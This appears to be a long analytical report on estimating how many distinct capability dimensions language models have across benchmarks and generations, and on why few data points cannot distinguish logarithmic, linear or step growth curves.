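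A tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05 units, the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52, and the one specific to MATH by 0.13. The effects on the factors specific to the other four benchmarks lie between −0.08 and 0.07. The effect on the general factor is also the most stable, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for MMLU-Pro. Increasing size therefore mostly raises the general factor, with some additional gain in knowledge.

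Differences in training can evidently spread models along axes that size barely affects, which makes new training recipes a more plausible way to raise d_eff than larger models. Hardy and colleagues treat a chat template as a sign of instruction tuning, and they find that models with one score 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval and 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR, the multi-step reasoning test. They suggest that instruction tuning may harm looser forms of reasoning, though the MuSR effect has a reliability of only 0.47.

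The design assigns one factor to each of the seven benchmarks, so the number of factors is not a finding about how many abilities there are. The benchmark-specific factors do add information. In held-out data, the seven-factor model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single factor. But the more flexible models could still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark labels only partly describe the remaining structure.

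*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of skills from data covering 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks, while accounting for model size and the amount of training text. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four, so the paper uses four skills and links them to mathematics, instruction-following, common sense and logical reasoning.

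Size and data affect these skills differently. Common sense has a coefficient of 0.84 for the logarithm of size and 0.38 for the logarithm of data, while mathematics has 0.43 for size and 0.77 for data. Instruction-following responds weakly to both, at 0.19 and 0.32. After adjusting for size and data, family differences in logical reasoning still correlate above 0.5 with those in both mathematics and common sense, so here too a few correlated abilities remain.

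The different coefficients suggest another way for d_eff to rise without a new ability. If every developer increased model size and data in the same proportion, all models would move in one direction through the four-skill space. If some developers built larger models while others trained small models on much more text, the larger models would gain more in common sense and the small ones more in mathematics. The models would then vary in more directions, even though Cai and colleagues' equation contains the same four skills.

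## Factor counts from different years and studies with a fixed list of abilities

Cai and colleagues settled on four skills, but other researchers have found anywhere from one to eight factors in tables of benchmark scores. Each count describes the models of its time, but the studies also used different sets of benchmarks and different rules for deciding which factors are real. These two choices explain the counts better than the year does, so putting the counts in order of date is not a good way to find a trend.

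### Five snapshots

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpret as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found two, a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, the highest count. Epoch AI found two, general capability and the "Claudiness" axis. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one.

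| Study | Year | Models | Battery | Rule for the count | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 tasks from HELM, a broad language suite | Hull method (fit against simplicity) | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 tests, nine of them drawn from MMLU | Model fit, after parallel analysis gave 1 | 2 (general factor 66%) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 2025 | 60 | 44 language tasks | Kaiser criterion and 85% of variance | 8 |
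| Epoch AI | 2025 | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Parallel analysis | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 2026 | 156 | 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis | Parallel analysis | 1 (75%) |

The factor counts neither rise nor fall steadily. Most of these studies can also be compared by effective dimensionality (d_eff), and those values fall slightly. The average correlation of 0.56 in the HELM data implies a d_eff of at most 2.95. Ilić and Gignac report all 66 correlations between their tests, and these give 1.69. A single factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance on ten similar benchmarks implies about 1.65, and Zhu's twelve benchmarks from July 2026 gave 1.56.

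The choice of tests is enough to explain why the first value is higher. The HELM data include four tests of language modelling, three of which measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. Instruction tuning tends to make models worse at this and better at reasoning. Its correlation is −0.50 with the language-modelling factor and 0.44 with the reasoning factor. The other four batteries consist of tasks with marked answers, so a language-modelling factor was unlikely to reappear in them. Its absence from later studies does not mean that models stopped differing in language-modelling ability.

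The reasoning factor depends heavily on which models were available. Two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, score 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and no other model scores above 1.04. Those two account for 78 per cent of the variance in the published reasoning scores. The three-factor model also fits poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where psychologists usually want at least 0.95. A separate Bayesian analysis also produced three factors, but it used the same 29 models. Burnell and colleagues warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included.

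### How parallel analysis sets the count

Several of these counts come from parallel analysis. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to the behaviour of AI agents, using 500 tables of simulated, normally distributed numbers instead of shuffled scores. The threshold for the first factor is the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalues from each table, the threshold for the second is the 95th percentile of the second-largest, and so on. Factors count as real until the first one whose eigenvalue falls below its threshold.

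The thresholds depend on the number of benchmarks, k, and the number of models, n. The largest eigenvalue that chance produces is roughly (1 + √(k/n))². This is about 1.3 for 12 tests and 591 models, but 3.9 for 27 tasks and 29 models. In the study with 29 models, a factor therefore has to explain as much variance as almost four tasks contribute to be distinguishable from noise.

A strong general factor creates a different problem by leaving little variance for the other factors. In the data of Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation of 0.73 implies a first eigenvalue of at least 9 out of 12, so the other eleven sum to at most 3. To pass parallel analysis, a second factor would need an eigenvalue above about 1.2, or 40 per cent of the remainder. Parallel analysis retained one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.814 (0.95 or more is acceptable). Using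 two ordinary factors raised the index only to 0.870.

Ilić and Gignac reached 0.977 with a model in which all 12 tests depend on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also share a group factor. They had expected four group factors. The final model also lets scores within three pairs of similar tests, such as European and American history, correlate beyond what these factors explain. One could count each pair as a small factor, so the same scores support a count of one, two or five. They also cite research in which parallel analysis gave the wrong number of factors in about 25 per cent of cases.

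The Kaiser criterion keeps too many factors when a battery is large. It keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above one, meaning that the factor explains more variance than a single benchmark does. That threshold is 20 per cent of the total variance with five benchmarks but 2.3 per cent with 44. Using this criterion, Krakauer got one factor from five benchmarks, and Maimon and colleagues got eight from 44 tasks. The criterion would keep about 18 factors from a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, so passing it is weak evidence that a factor is real.

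Some of the eight factors look weakly supported. No listed task has a loading stronger than 0.38 on the sixth, labelled social and ethical judgement. But the eight factors reappeared with little rotation when Maimon and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the models at random, which is evidence in their favour. Any two such samples share many models, so this is an easier test than comparing separate halves.

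Counts also vary within a single year and under a single rule. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance and parallel analysis accepts up to three, but two factors or more than three sometimes worked better for predicting unseen results. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also uses three, because they stayed stable and interpretable when the data were split at random. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, parallel analysis found five factors among the 19 subtasks of a single benchmark, more than it found across whole batteries. Because the rule and the choice of tasks can change the count this much, a difference of one or two factors between years is very weak evidence of a trend.

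### What the second axis could mean

Epoch AI's battery is broader than most of the others, and its first component explains only about half of the variance. Agentic tasks, such as simulated office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, have the largest positive weights on Claudiness. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled each gap with an average from the five most similar cases, which adds some uncertainty to the second component.

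Burnham offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The two worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

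This limits what we can learn about the ambient capability dimension, D, from any factor count. In the contingent world, D could be large and could grow while the count stayed at one. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for and checking whether the scores still follow general capability.

Haznitrama and colleagues have data close to this from ten models that took three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks, but one component, picture puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95 per cent interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles may or may not measure something separate. The result still shows how easily a battery with one factor could leave an ability out.

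### Later models on earlier factors

Maimon and colleagues also tested whether a new generation of models needs new factors. They extracted factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The normalised error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones, depending on how many they held out. They conclude that the improvements "correspond to movement within an existing capability structure rather than new dimensions."

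The numbers hardly support this conclusion. Reconstruction can only place a model on the old axes, so anything new about the model adds to the error, and the error more than tripled. Some increase is normal for models the method was not fitted to, but the average error was only 0.095 in a separate test that held out 20 models one at a time. If the two errors are on the same scale, being left out of the fit does not alone explain the increase.

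The extra error does not prove that there is a new dimension either, because it could come from unrelated quirks on individual tasks, and the largest deviations were in one family, Cohere's Command models. With a new dimension, errors would rise and fall together across tasks, so that several newer models would do better than predicted on the same group of tasks. Maimon and colleagues do not report checking for this pattern, and 12 models would be a small sample for detecting it.

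### An index with four axes

A Bayesian rebuild of Epoch AI's capability index, from the summer of 2026, replaces its single score with four. It covers AI models and nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts, and the humans are the main reason for the extra scores. Most people find ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles easy and score near guessing level on GPQA, while many AI models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking can reproduce both patterns.

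Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four non-negative weights that determine how much each ability counts. The weighted sum, compared with the benchmark's difficulty, passes through an S-shaped curve to give an expected score. The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) |
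| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA subsets, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (school science), BoolQ |

The four axes allow different rankings for different kinds of work. The best models are above every human level on scientific knowledge, but on fluid intelligence they are probably above average people and below experts. The four-axis version also predicts held-out scores far better than the one-axis version, by about 1,000 units of log probability (standard error 33). Much of that gain may come from telling humans and AI models apart, since the data include both, so it does not show that the AI models differ among themselves along four axes.

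The number four has weaker support. Only 6 per cent of the cells in the score matrix are filled, and without further assumptions repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore required higher human levels to be at least as good as lower ones on every axis, and added a mild expectation that each release improves on its predecessor. With both assumptions, all runs found the same four axes, whereas runs limited to three axes still split into two groups. Four axes are therefore more stable than three, but this comparison does not show whether five would predict better. Even with four axes, four of the ten runs placed the human levels and 18 of the models differently from the other six.

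The fourth axis, legacy question answering, may partly separate old tests from new ones. The benchmarks that define it most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and no frontier model has a score on them. A battery that keeps retired benchmarks could gain an axis of this kind in each period, regardless of how the models' abilities changed, and these axes could be mistaken for growth in capability dimensions.

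### Fixed lists of abilities

Other studies start with a fixed list of abilities and track the level of each one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced the longest such list, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which has 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and several fields of knowledge. A language model rated each question's demand on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for the highest. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which makes 289,944 ratings.

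A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale than on this one. Adding other models to the analysis would change a factor score but does not change this score, so ADeLe is better suited than factor analysis to comparing levels across generations.

A 2026 trend analysis used the scores of 21 models and merged the 18 scales into ten groups. For each group, it fitted a straight line through the models that set a new record when they were released. The lines fitted well for every group except attention and scanning, and no group showed a plateau. In all ten groups, the line and at least one model have passed level 5.

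These results are good evidence that levels rose broadly, but weaker evidence about the shape of the rise. The analysis fitted only straight lines and did not compare them with a curve that slows down. No question in the first version has a rating above 5, so the scores of the strongest models are partly extrapolations. The shape also depends on the units. Each level on the volume scale means a task that takes a person about ten times as long, so a straight line there is exponential growth in task length. The other scales have no natural unit, and defining their levels differently could turn their straight lines into curves. The data cover only text and include no Claude models.

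Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) track a shorter list of abilities more closely in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They first gave six models parts of a standard human intelligence test, on which the average person scores 100. Working-memory scores were between 139 and 150, near the ceiling, while perceptual-reasoning scores were between 50 and 81, mostly at the floor. Neither range leaves much room to measure progress, so the researchers built nine harder subtests with 428 questions in total and gave them to six Gemini models.

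These six models, which the paper counts as six generations, come from three product generations, each with a smaller Flash model and a larger Pro model. The paper reports the odds of a correct answer relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash, adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The odds rose by factors of 5.4 and 5.9 from one Flash model to the next, and by 6.1 and 5.1 from one Pro model to the next. Growth per product generation was therefore nearly constant on a logarithmic scale.

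The gains were uneven across subtests, but one of the main gaps closed. Two subtests pose the same type of algebra problem, one in words and one in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 percentage points higher on the version in words. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the models' architecture favours language, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 questions right on both. Scores for finding the missing part of a picture rose more slowly, from 53 to 80 per cent.

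### Counting abilities above a threshold

A fixed list cannot reveal a new dimension. ADeLe will have 18 scales however the models change, and an ability that none of them covers will not appear. What researchers can count is how many of the listed abilities have passed a set level. For the nine Gemini subtests, the published accuracies give these counts:

| Gemini model | Subtests at 50% or more | At 80% or more | At 95% or more |
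|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 Flash | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 3.0 Flash | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 3.1 Pro | 9 | 8 | 7 |

For the same models and scores, the pattern of growth in the factor count depends on the threshold. At 50 per cent, the count grows quickly at first and stops growing by the third model. At 80 per cent, it grows slowly at first, then climbs and levels off. At 95 per cent, nearly all of the growth comes in the second half. Someone could therefore show sub-linear growth, or its absence, by choosing the threshold.

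The counts can also change with a single answer because the tests are small. Each working-memory subtest has only 18 questions, so one answer is worth almost 6 percentage points. With one more correct answer on the missing-part subtest, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have reached 80 per cent on all nine.

A threshold count also measures something different from d_eff. The six Gemini models' scores on the nine subtests give a d_eff of about 1.25, because most of the subtest scores improved together. Over the same series, the count at 80 per cent rose from one to eight. The count can therefore grow rapidly while the models still differ mostly along a single axis.

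The count must eventually flatten because it cannot exceed the number of abilities on the list. Suppose a list has 18 abilities, and each generation of models has a 30 per cent chance of passing the threshold on each ability that earlier generations had not passed. The expected totals over five generations are 5.4, 9.2, 11.8, 13.7 and 15.0, so the gain per generation shrinks from 3.8 to 1.3 even though the chance of passing stays the same. A log-linear fit to these totals, d = 5.3 + 6.0 ln(g), accounts for more than 99 per cent of their variance, yet it would exceed the list's 18 abilities by the ninth generation.

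## Fitting a growth curve to a few generations

A search that included the later appendices of Wang's paper found no published sub-linear or log-linear law of growth in capability dimensions. Anyone who wants to test the hypothesis therefore has to fit a curve to estimates that researchers made for other purposes, such as the four values of d_eff from Krakauer's release periods. Those four values are compatible with nearly every curve one might propose.

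### The candidates

In these formulas, d is the dimensionality, g is the generation number, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | d = a | Generations differ only by chance |
| Linear | d = a + bg | Each generation adds b dimensions |
| Logarithmic | d = a + b ln(g) | Each doubling of g adds 0.69b dimensions, without limit |
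| Power law | d = a·g^c, with c between 0 and 1 | Each doubling of g multiplies d by 2^c, without limit |
| Saturating | d = m − a·e^(−rg) | Each step is a fixed fraction of the last, and d never passes m |
| Step | d = a before a change of training method, a + b after it | Growth happens only when the method changes |

The logarithmic, power-law and saturating curves are all sub-linear. They can give similar values in early generations but very different values later. Suppose d is 2 in the first generation and 3 in the second. In the third generation, the logarithmic curve gives 3.6, the power law gives 3.8, and a saturating curve with a ceiling of 4 gives 3.5. By the sixteenth, they give 6.0, 10.1 and 4.0 respectively, while a straight line gives 17.

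The logarithmic curve also depends on where the numbering starts. The steps between four successive generations are 0.69b, 0.41b and 0.29b if they are numbered 1 to 4, but 0.18b, 0.15b and 0.13b if they are numbered 5 to 8, which is nearly a straight line. Renumbering changes only the intercept of a linear fit. Nothing in the history of language models settles which models were generation one, so "logarithmic in generation" means little unless the starting point is specified.

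The step curve is closest to Krakauer's account, in which new training methods open new dimensions. Over many generations, these steps would look linear if new methods arrived at regular intervals, and sub-linear if they became rarer.

### Two meanings of "log-linear"

"Log-linear" can mean the logarithmic curve above, but many researchers use the word for ln(d) = a + bg. That equation describes exponential growth, in which each generation adds more than the one before, whereas growth slows on the logarithmic curve.

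Both are in current use. *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much agents improve at a task over two hours. Its "log-linear fit" is a line through the logarithm of that gain, and the gain doubles about every three months across model generations. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a log-linear fit to SWE-bench Verified means that the odds of solving a task grow about 5.8-fold a year. Ruan and colleagues put the logarithm on compute, so in their law each further unit of ability requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor, such as ten.

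*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) shows how easily logarithmic and power-law curves can be confused. It fits a search-quality score to a + b·log₁₀(N) at six values of N between 5,000 and 200,000, and describes the good fit as support for "the classic power-law scaling picture". But that formula is logarithmic, and the study had preregistered a power law. The paper discloses the change and justifies it on the grounds that the score is confined between 0 and 1 and falls almost in a straight line against log N. It also reports that both curves lead to the same qualitative conclusion, which is likely when the data cover so short a range.

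Capability can grow logarithmically with compute and still grow linearly with model generation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates a model's capability C to its training compute F within a family by C = k log F + b. If every generation uses m times as much compute as the last, C rises by k log m each time. The same would hold for dimensionality, d. If one dimension appeared with every tenfold increase in compute, and compute rose tenfold per generation, d would grow by one per generation. For d to grow logarithmically with generation instead, the tenfold increase in compute from the first generation to the second would have to add as many dimensions as the ten-thousandfold increase from the fourth to the eighth. Returns to compute would then diminish far faster than scaling laws usually imply.

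### A worked fit

The four release periods gave d_eff values of 1.50, 1.18, 1.52 and 1.87. Numbering them 1 to 4, the least-squares line, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, is

d = 1.155 + 0.145g.

The fitted line passes through 1.30, 1.45, 1.59 and 1.74, and its squared errors add up to 0.133. Estimating two constants from four points leaves two degrees of freedom, so the typical scatter around the line is √(0.133/2), or 0.26. Dividing by √5, which reflects how widely the values of g are spread, gives a standard error of 0.115 for the slope. With two degrees of freedom, a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, compared with about two for a large sample. The interval for the slope therefore runs from −0.35 to 0.64 dimensions per generation, so the data are compatible with either decline or growth.

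The logarithmic fit is d = 1.33 + 0.24 ln(g), with squared errors of 0.177, so the line is closer. The usual way to compare such fits is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. For least squares it is

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2K,

where n is the number of points, S is the sum of squared errors and K is the number of estimated parameters, including the size of the noise. A lower value is better. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second charges for each parameter, because a more flexible curve gets closer to the points even when it is wrong. The line and the logarithmic curve both have K = 3, so their AICs differ by 4 ln(0.177/0.133), about 1.1. That makes the data about 1.8 times as probable under the line, with both curves at their best fit. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference below 2 is too small to choose by.

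| Curve | Squared error | AIC above the lowest | Projected d at g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.238 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Linear | 0.133 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.177 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Power law (c = 0.18) | 0.170 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Exponential | 0.124 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Step after the third period | 0.073 | 0 | 1.9 |

The logarithmic curve ranks last, below even the constant. The table omits the saturating curve because its best fit has no finite ceiling. Its error keeps shrinking as the ceiling rises, and the curve approaches the straight line. The "logarithmic" and "exponential" curves in the table are both called log-linear, but they differ by almost one dimension by the eighth generation.

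The step ranks first by AIC, but this is weak support for Krakauer's account. The step's upper level is set by the last point alone, so it fits that point exactly. Its position comes from period boundaries that Krakauer drew already knowing the history of the models. Counting the position as another parameter would add 2 to the step's AIC and cut its lead over the exponential to about 0.1.

AIC is itself unreliable for so few points, because it charges too little for parameters when data are scarce. The standard remedy adds a correction of

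2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1).

With K = 3, the correction is 1.5 for 20 points, 12 for six and 24 for five. For four points the denominator is zero, so the corrected criterion is undefined. We might still be able to compare the line with the logarithmic curve, because both would receive the same correction. But the constant has K = 2 and a finite correction of 12, so we cannot use the corrected criterion to test whether d grew at all.

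The correction can also reverse conclusions from slightly longer series. Krakauer used plain AIC to choose curves for the best score over time on each of five benchmarks, with seven to ten points per benchmark. An S-shaped curve had the lowest AIC on three of them, including MMLU, by a margin of 1.1, and HumanEval, by 2.3, where the curve levels off at an impossible 104 per cent. If the noise counts as a parameter, the S-shaped curves have K = 5 and the line has K = 3, and the line has the lowest corrected AIC on all five benchmarks. A straight line can't be the true curve for a score that stops at 100 per cent, but seven to ten points are too few to justify a more complex one.

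The projections are even less certain. For the eighth generation, the line predicts a d_eff of 2.3 and the logarithmic curve predicts 1.8, but the 95 per cent interval for a new observation runs from −0.7 to 5.3 for the line and from −0.3 to 4.0 for the curve. On a battery of four benchmarks, d_eff must be between 1 and 4, so neither interval excludes any possible value.

### Why four points cannot show curvature

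Showing that growth is sub-linear requires detecting curvature, and a logarithmic curve has very little over four generations. For generations 1 to 4, ln(g) is 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. The best-fitting straight line misses these values by 0.11, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.09, an average of 0.10. A logarithmic curve with coefficient b therefore differs from its best-fitting straight line by about 0.10b on average. With the fitted b of 0.24, that is 0.024, less than a tenth of the scatter in the data.

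If growth were logarithmic, with this coefficient and this much scatter, the logarithmic curve would fit a set of four values better than the other curve about 52 per cent of the time.

The four values curve upwards, the opposite of a sub-linear trend, because d_eff falls and then rises. Adding a quadratic term to the line reduces the squared errors from 0.133 to 0.021, and the curvature accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in the four values. It is still not significant (p = 0.26), because only one degree of freedom remains to estimate the noise. Ilić and Gignac related general ability to parameter count across 579 models and found that the gains shrink as models get larger. Their curved fit explained only 6.3 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line, but with so many models that improvement was significant (p < 0.001).

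A longer series helps more than one might expect, because the logarithmic curve and the straight line diverge as generations are added. The last column below assumes that growth is truly logarithmic and that the errors are independent. It gives the largest standard error each value of d can have if the logarithmic curve is to fit better than the line 95 per cent of the time.

| Generations | Average gap between curve and line | Largest tolerable standard error |
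|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10b | 0.06b |
| 8 | 0.16b | 0.16b |
| 12 | 0.19b | 0.25b |

A good fit to three points is worth even less. Amin's three scaling regimes have d_eff values of 1.38, 1.22 and 1.15, and the curve d = 1.38 − 0.21 ln(g) accounts for more than 99 per cent of their variance. This looks like better evidence for a logarithmic law of collapse than exists for any law of growth, but the curve would put d_eff below 1 by the sixth regime, which is impossible.

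### What the fit leaves out

The interval from −0.35 to 0.64 assumes that every value of d_eff has the same random error. The real errors are unequal and probably large. In the competition period, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73 across seven models. If all the correlations were equal, an average of 0.63 would raise d_eff by 0.29, twice the fitted growth per generation. The standard error of a single correlation over seven models is about 0.2. Weighting each period by its number of models, a crude allowance for unequal precision, raises the slope from 0.145 to 0.19. Neither the interval nor the weighting accounts for the artefact of cohort size, which pushes every value in the same direction and so would not show up as scatter.

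A researcher could get more points by using overlapping cohorts. Krakauer's expanding window turns 22 models into a series of 19 values. But the windows overlap so much that simple averages over 20 and 21 models would correlate at 0.98. Such a series is smooth whatever the models do, so almost any curve fits it well, and the standard error from an ordinary regression would be far too small. Overlap can also make a sudden step look like slowing growth. If a measure is 0 for ten old models and 1 for every new one, the average over the window rises to 0.09, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.29 as the first four new models are added.

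Changing the set of benchmarks can also produce a sub-linear curve. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.4 and the set grows from four benchmarks to seven, one per generation, d_eff rises from 2.70 to 3.05, 3.33 and 3.57. The steps shrink from 0.35 to 0.24 although the models have not changed. Replacing benchmarks can also raise d_eff. Wang computed it for the same 148 models on the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard and on the six that replaced them. The old set gave 2.70 (95 per cent interval 2.46 to 2.89) and the new one 3.27 (2.85 to 3.60). A study that followed the leaderboard through the switch would have recorded a rise of 0.57 from the change of benchmarks alone.

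Analysts have similar freedom in choosing the cohort. On the newer battery, Wang's d_eff is 2.86 if "frontier" means the top half of the models and 3.68 if it means the top fifth. That difference is larger than the rise from 1.18 to 1.87 across Krakauer's periods.

Then there are the boundaries between generations. With 22 models in order of release, there are 286 ways to cut the list into four consecutive groups of at least three. Krakauer had reasons for the cuts, but other cuts would also have been reasonable, and they give different answers:

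| Series | d_eff | Slope of the line | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four periods | 1.50, 1.18, 1.52, 1.87 | 0.145 | Falls, then rises |
| Early period dropped | 1.18, 1.52, 1.87 | 0.345 | Equal steps |
| First two periods merged | about 1.10, 1.52, 1.87 | 0.39 | Shrinking steps |

Dropping the early period is easy to justify, since it has only three models spread over four years. The remaining values happen to lie on a straight line to within rounding, and this coincidence makes the fit look more precise than it is. The 95 per cent interval for the slope shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.38, and the line beats the logarithmic curve by about 18 AIC points, a difference most textbooks would call decisive.

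The value for the first two periods merged comes from Krakauer's expanding window. When Claude 3 Opus was added in early 2024, the window held nearly the same models as those two periods together. The first component explained 95.5 per cent of the variance, which implies a d_eff of about 1.10. From there, d_eff rises by 0.42 and then 0.35, so merging the two periods turns a dip and a recovery into sub-linear growth. But using dates instead of period numbers weakens the trend. A line fitted against the midpoints of the four periods explains 16 per cent of the variance in d_eff, compared with 44 per cent for a line fitted against the numbers 1 to 4.

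Finally, whether the models appear to diverge at an increasing, steady or decreasing rate depends on which measure is plotted. From the large-model period to the reasoning period, the average correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.73 to 0.43, so the second drop is larger than the first. Over the same two steps, d_eff rises by equal amounts, while its logarithm rises by 0.25 and then 0.21, which is a slowdown.

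The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that going from a 50 per cent to a 73 per cent to an 88 per cent chance of beating someone on a maths test is not the same as gaining one unit of ability and then another, although a standard statistical model would score it that way. d_eff is slightly easier to interpret, because a value of 3 is what three equal, uncorrelated axes would produce. But nobody has shown that going from 1 to 2 is the same amount of change as going from 2 to 3.

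Different estimators can even give different growth laws for the same models. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) measured the dimensionality of language models' internal states in two ways. The number of linear dimensions grew in proportion to the width of the network, reaching the thousands, while the intrinsic dimension, which allows for curved surfaces, stayed at around ten. These are dimensions within a single model, not differences between models, but a growth law for those differences also depends on both the estimator and the quantity it estimates.

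### Reasons to expect slowing

If the data cannot distinguish between growth curves, theory might supply a prior expectation. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the most explicit argument. It assumes a fixed collection of tasks, each with a fixed probability of being drawn, and a series of systems in which each system can solve every task its predecessors could. U(n) is the probability that system n solves a randomly drawn task. Under these assumptions U(n) never falls, and it cannot exceed 1, so it must converge. The gain from one system to the next, U(n + 1) − U(n), therefore tends to zero.

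The proof is correct, but it constrains the curve little because it restricts only the long run. A series of systems that solve 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent of the tasks satisfies every assumption, even though its gains grow from 4 points to 30. For prediction tasks, Majumdar also bounds each gain by twice the prior weight of all hypotheses too complex for the current system. That weight depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so the bound does not yield a curve to fit. The theorem would also exclude a logarithmic law for the share of tasks solved, because a logarithm grows without bound.

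More importantly, the theorem concerns the share of tasks solved, not the number of dimensions, and the two can grow in different ways. Suppose the first generation solves half of all tasks, the second adds a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and each new batch requires one ability unrelated to the earlier ones. The share of tasks solved then shows diminishing returns, with each gain half the previous one, while the number of abilities grows linearly, by one per generation.

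The assumptions are also doubtful for this purpose. A fixed collection of tasks includes few of the kinds of work that nobody thought to ask of earlier models. Later models sometimes lose abilities that earlier ones had, as when instruction tuning makes a model worse at language modelling.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead models progress in the technology, with separate S-shaped curves for base models and reasoning. In the fit, the base component grew fastest just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and reasoning is projected to pass its own point of fastest growth soon. The S-shaped model had a lower error than an exponential, but the paper concedes that the extra parameters make the comparison with METR's exponential trend "not rigorous", and that the model assumes a plateau unless breakthroughs occur. These curves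 describe how capable models are. If dimensions behaved the same way, they would rise with each new training method and then level off, and the long-run trend would depend on how often new methods arrive, which the theory does not specify.

There is at least one argument for acceleration instead. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) takes as an axiom that the number of quality dimensions an evaluator would have to check grows combinatorially as an agent gets more tools. Theory therefore gives no strong reason to prefer a slowing curve for D.

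### A study that could decide

Most of the parts for a better test already exist. It would begin with an anchor battery, a fixed set of questions that every model, old or new, answers under the same conditions. The newest models should fail many of the questions, and the oldest should pass some. The questions should also stay private, because developers optimise against benchmarks they can see. The ADeLe collection is a possible starting point. Its difficulty ratings came from a language model, but *tracking ai progress across 18 cognitive dimensions adele* reports that they agreed with human ratings on a subset of the questions. The knowledge scales run from primary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5, so designers could pick questions with an even spread of difficulty. They would also have to write harder ones, since the strongest models have passed the top of the scale. New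 benchmarks could go into a second battery with its own estimates, so that changing tests never affects the main series.

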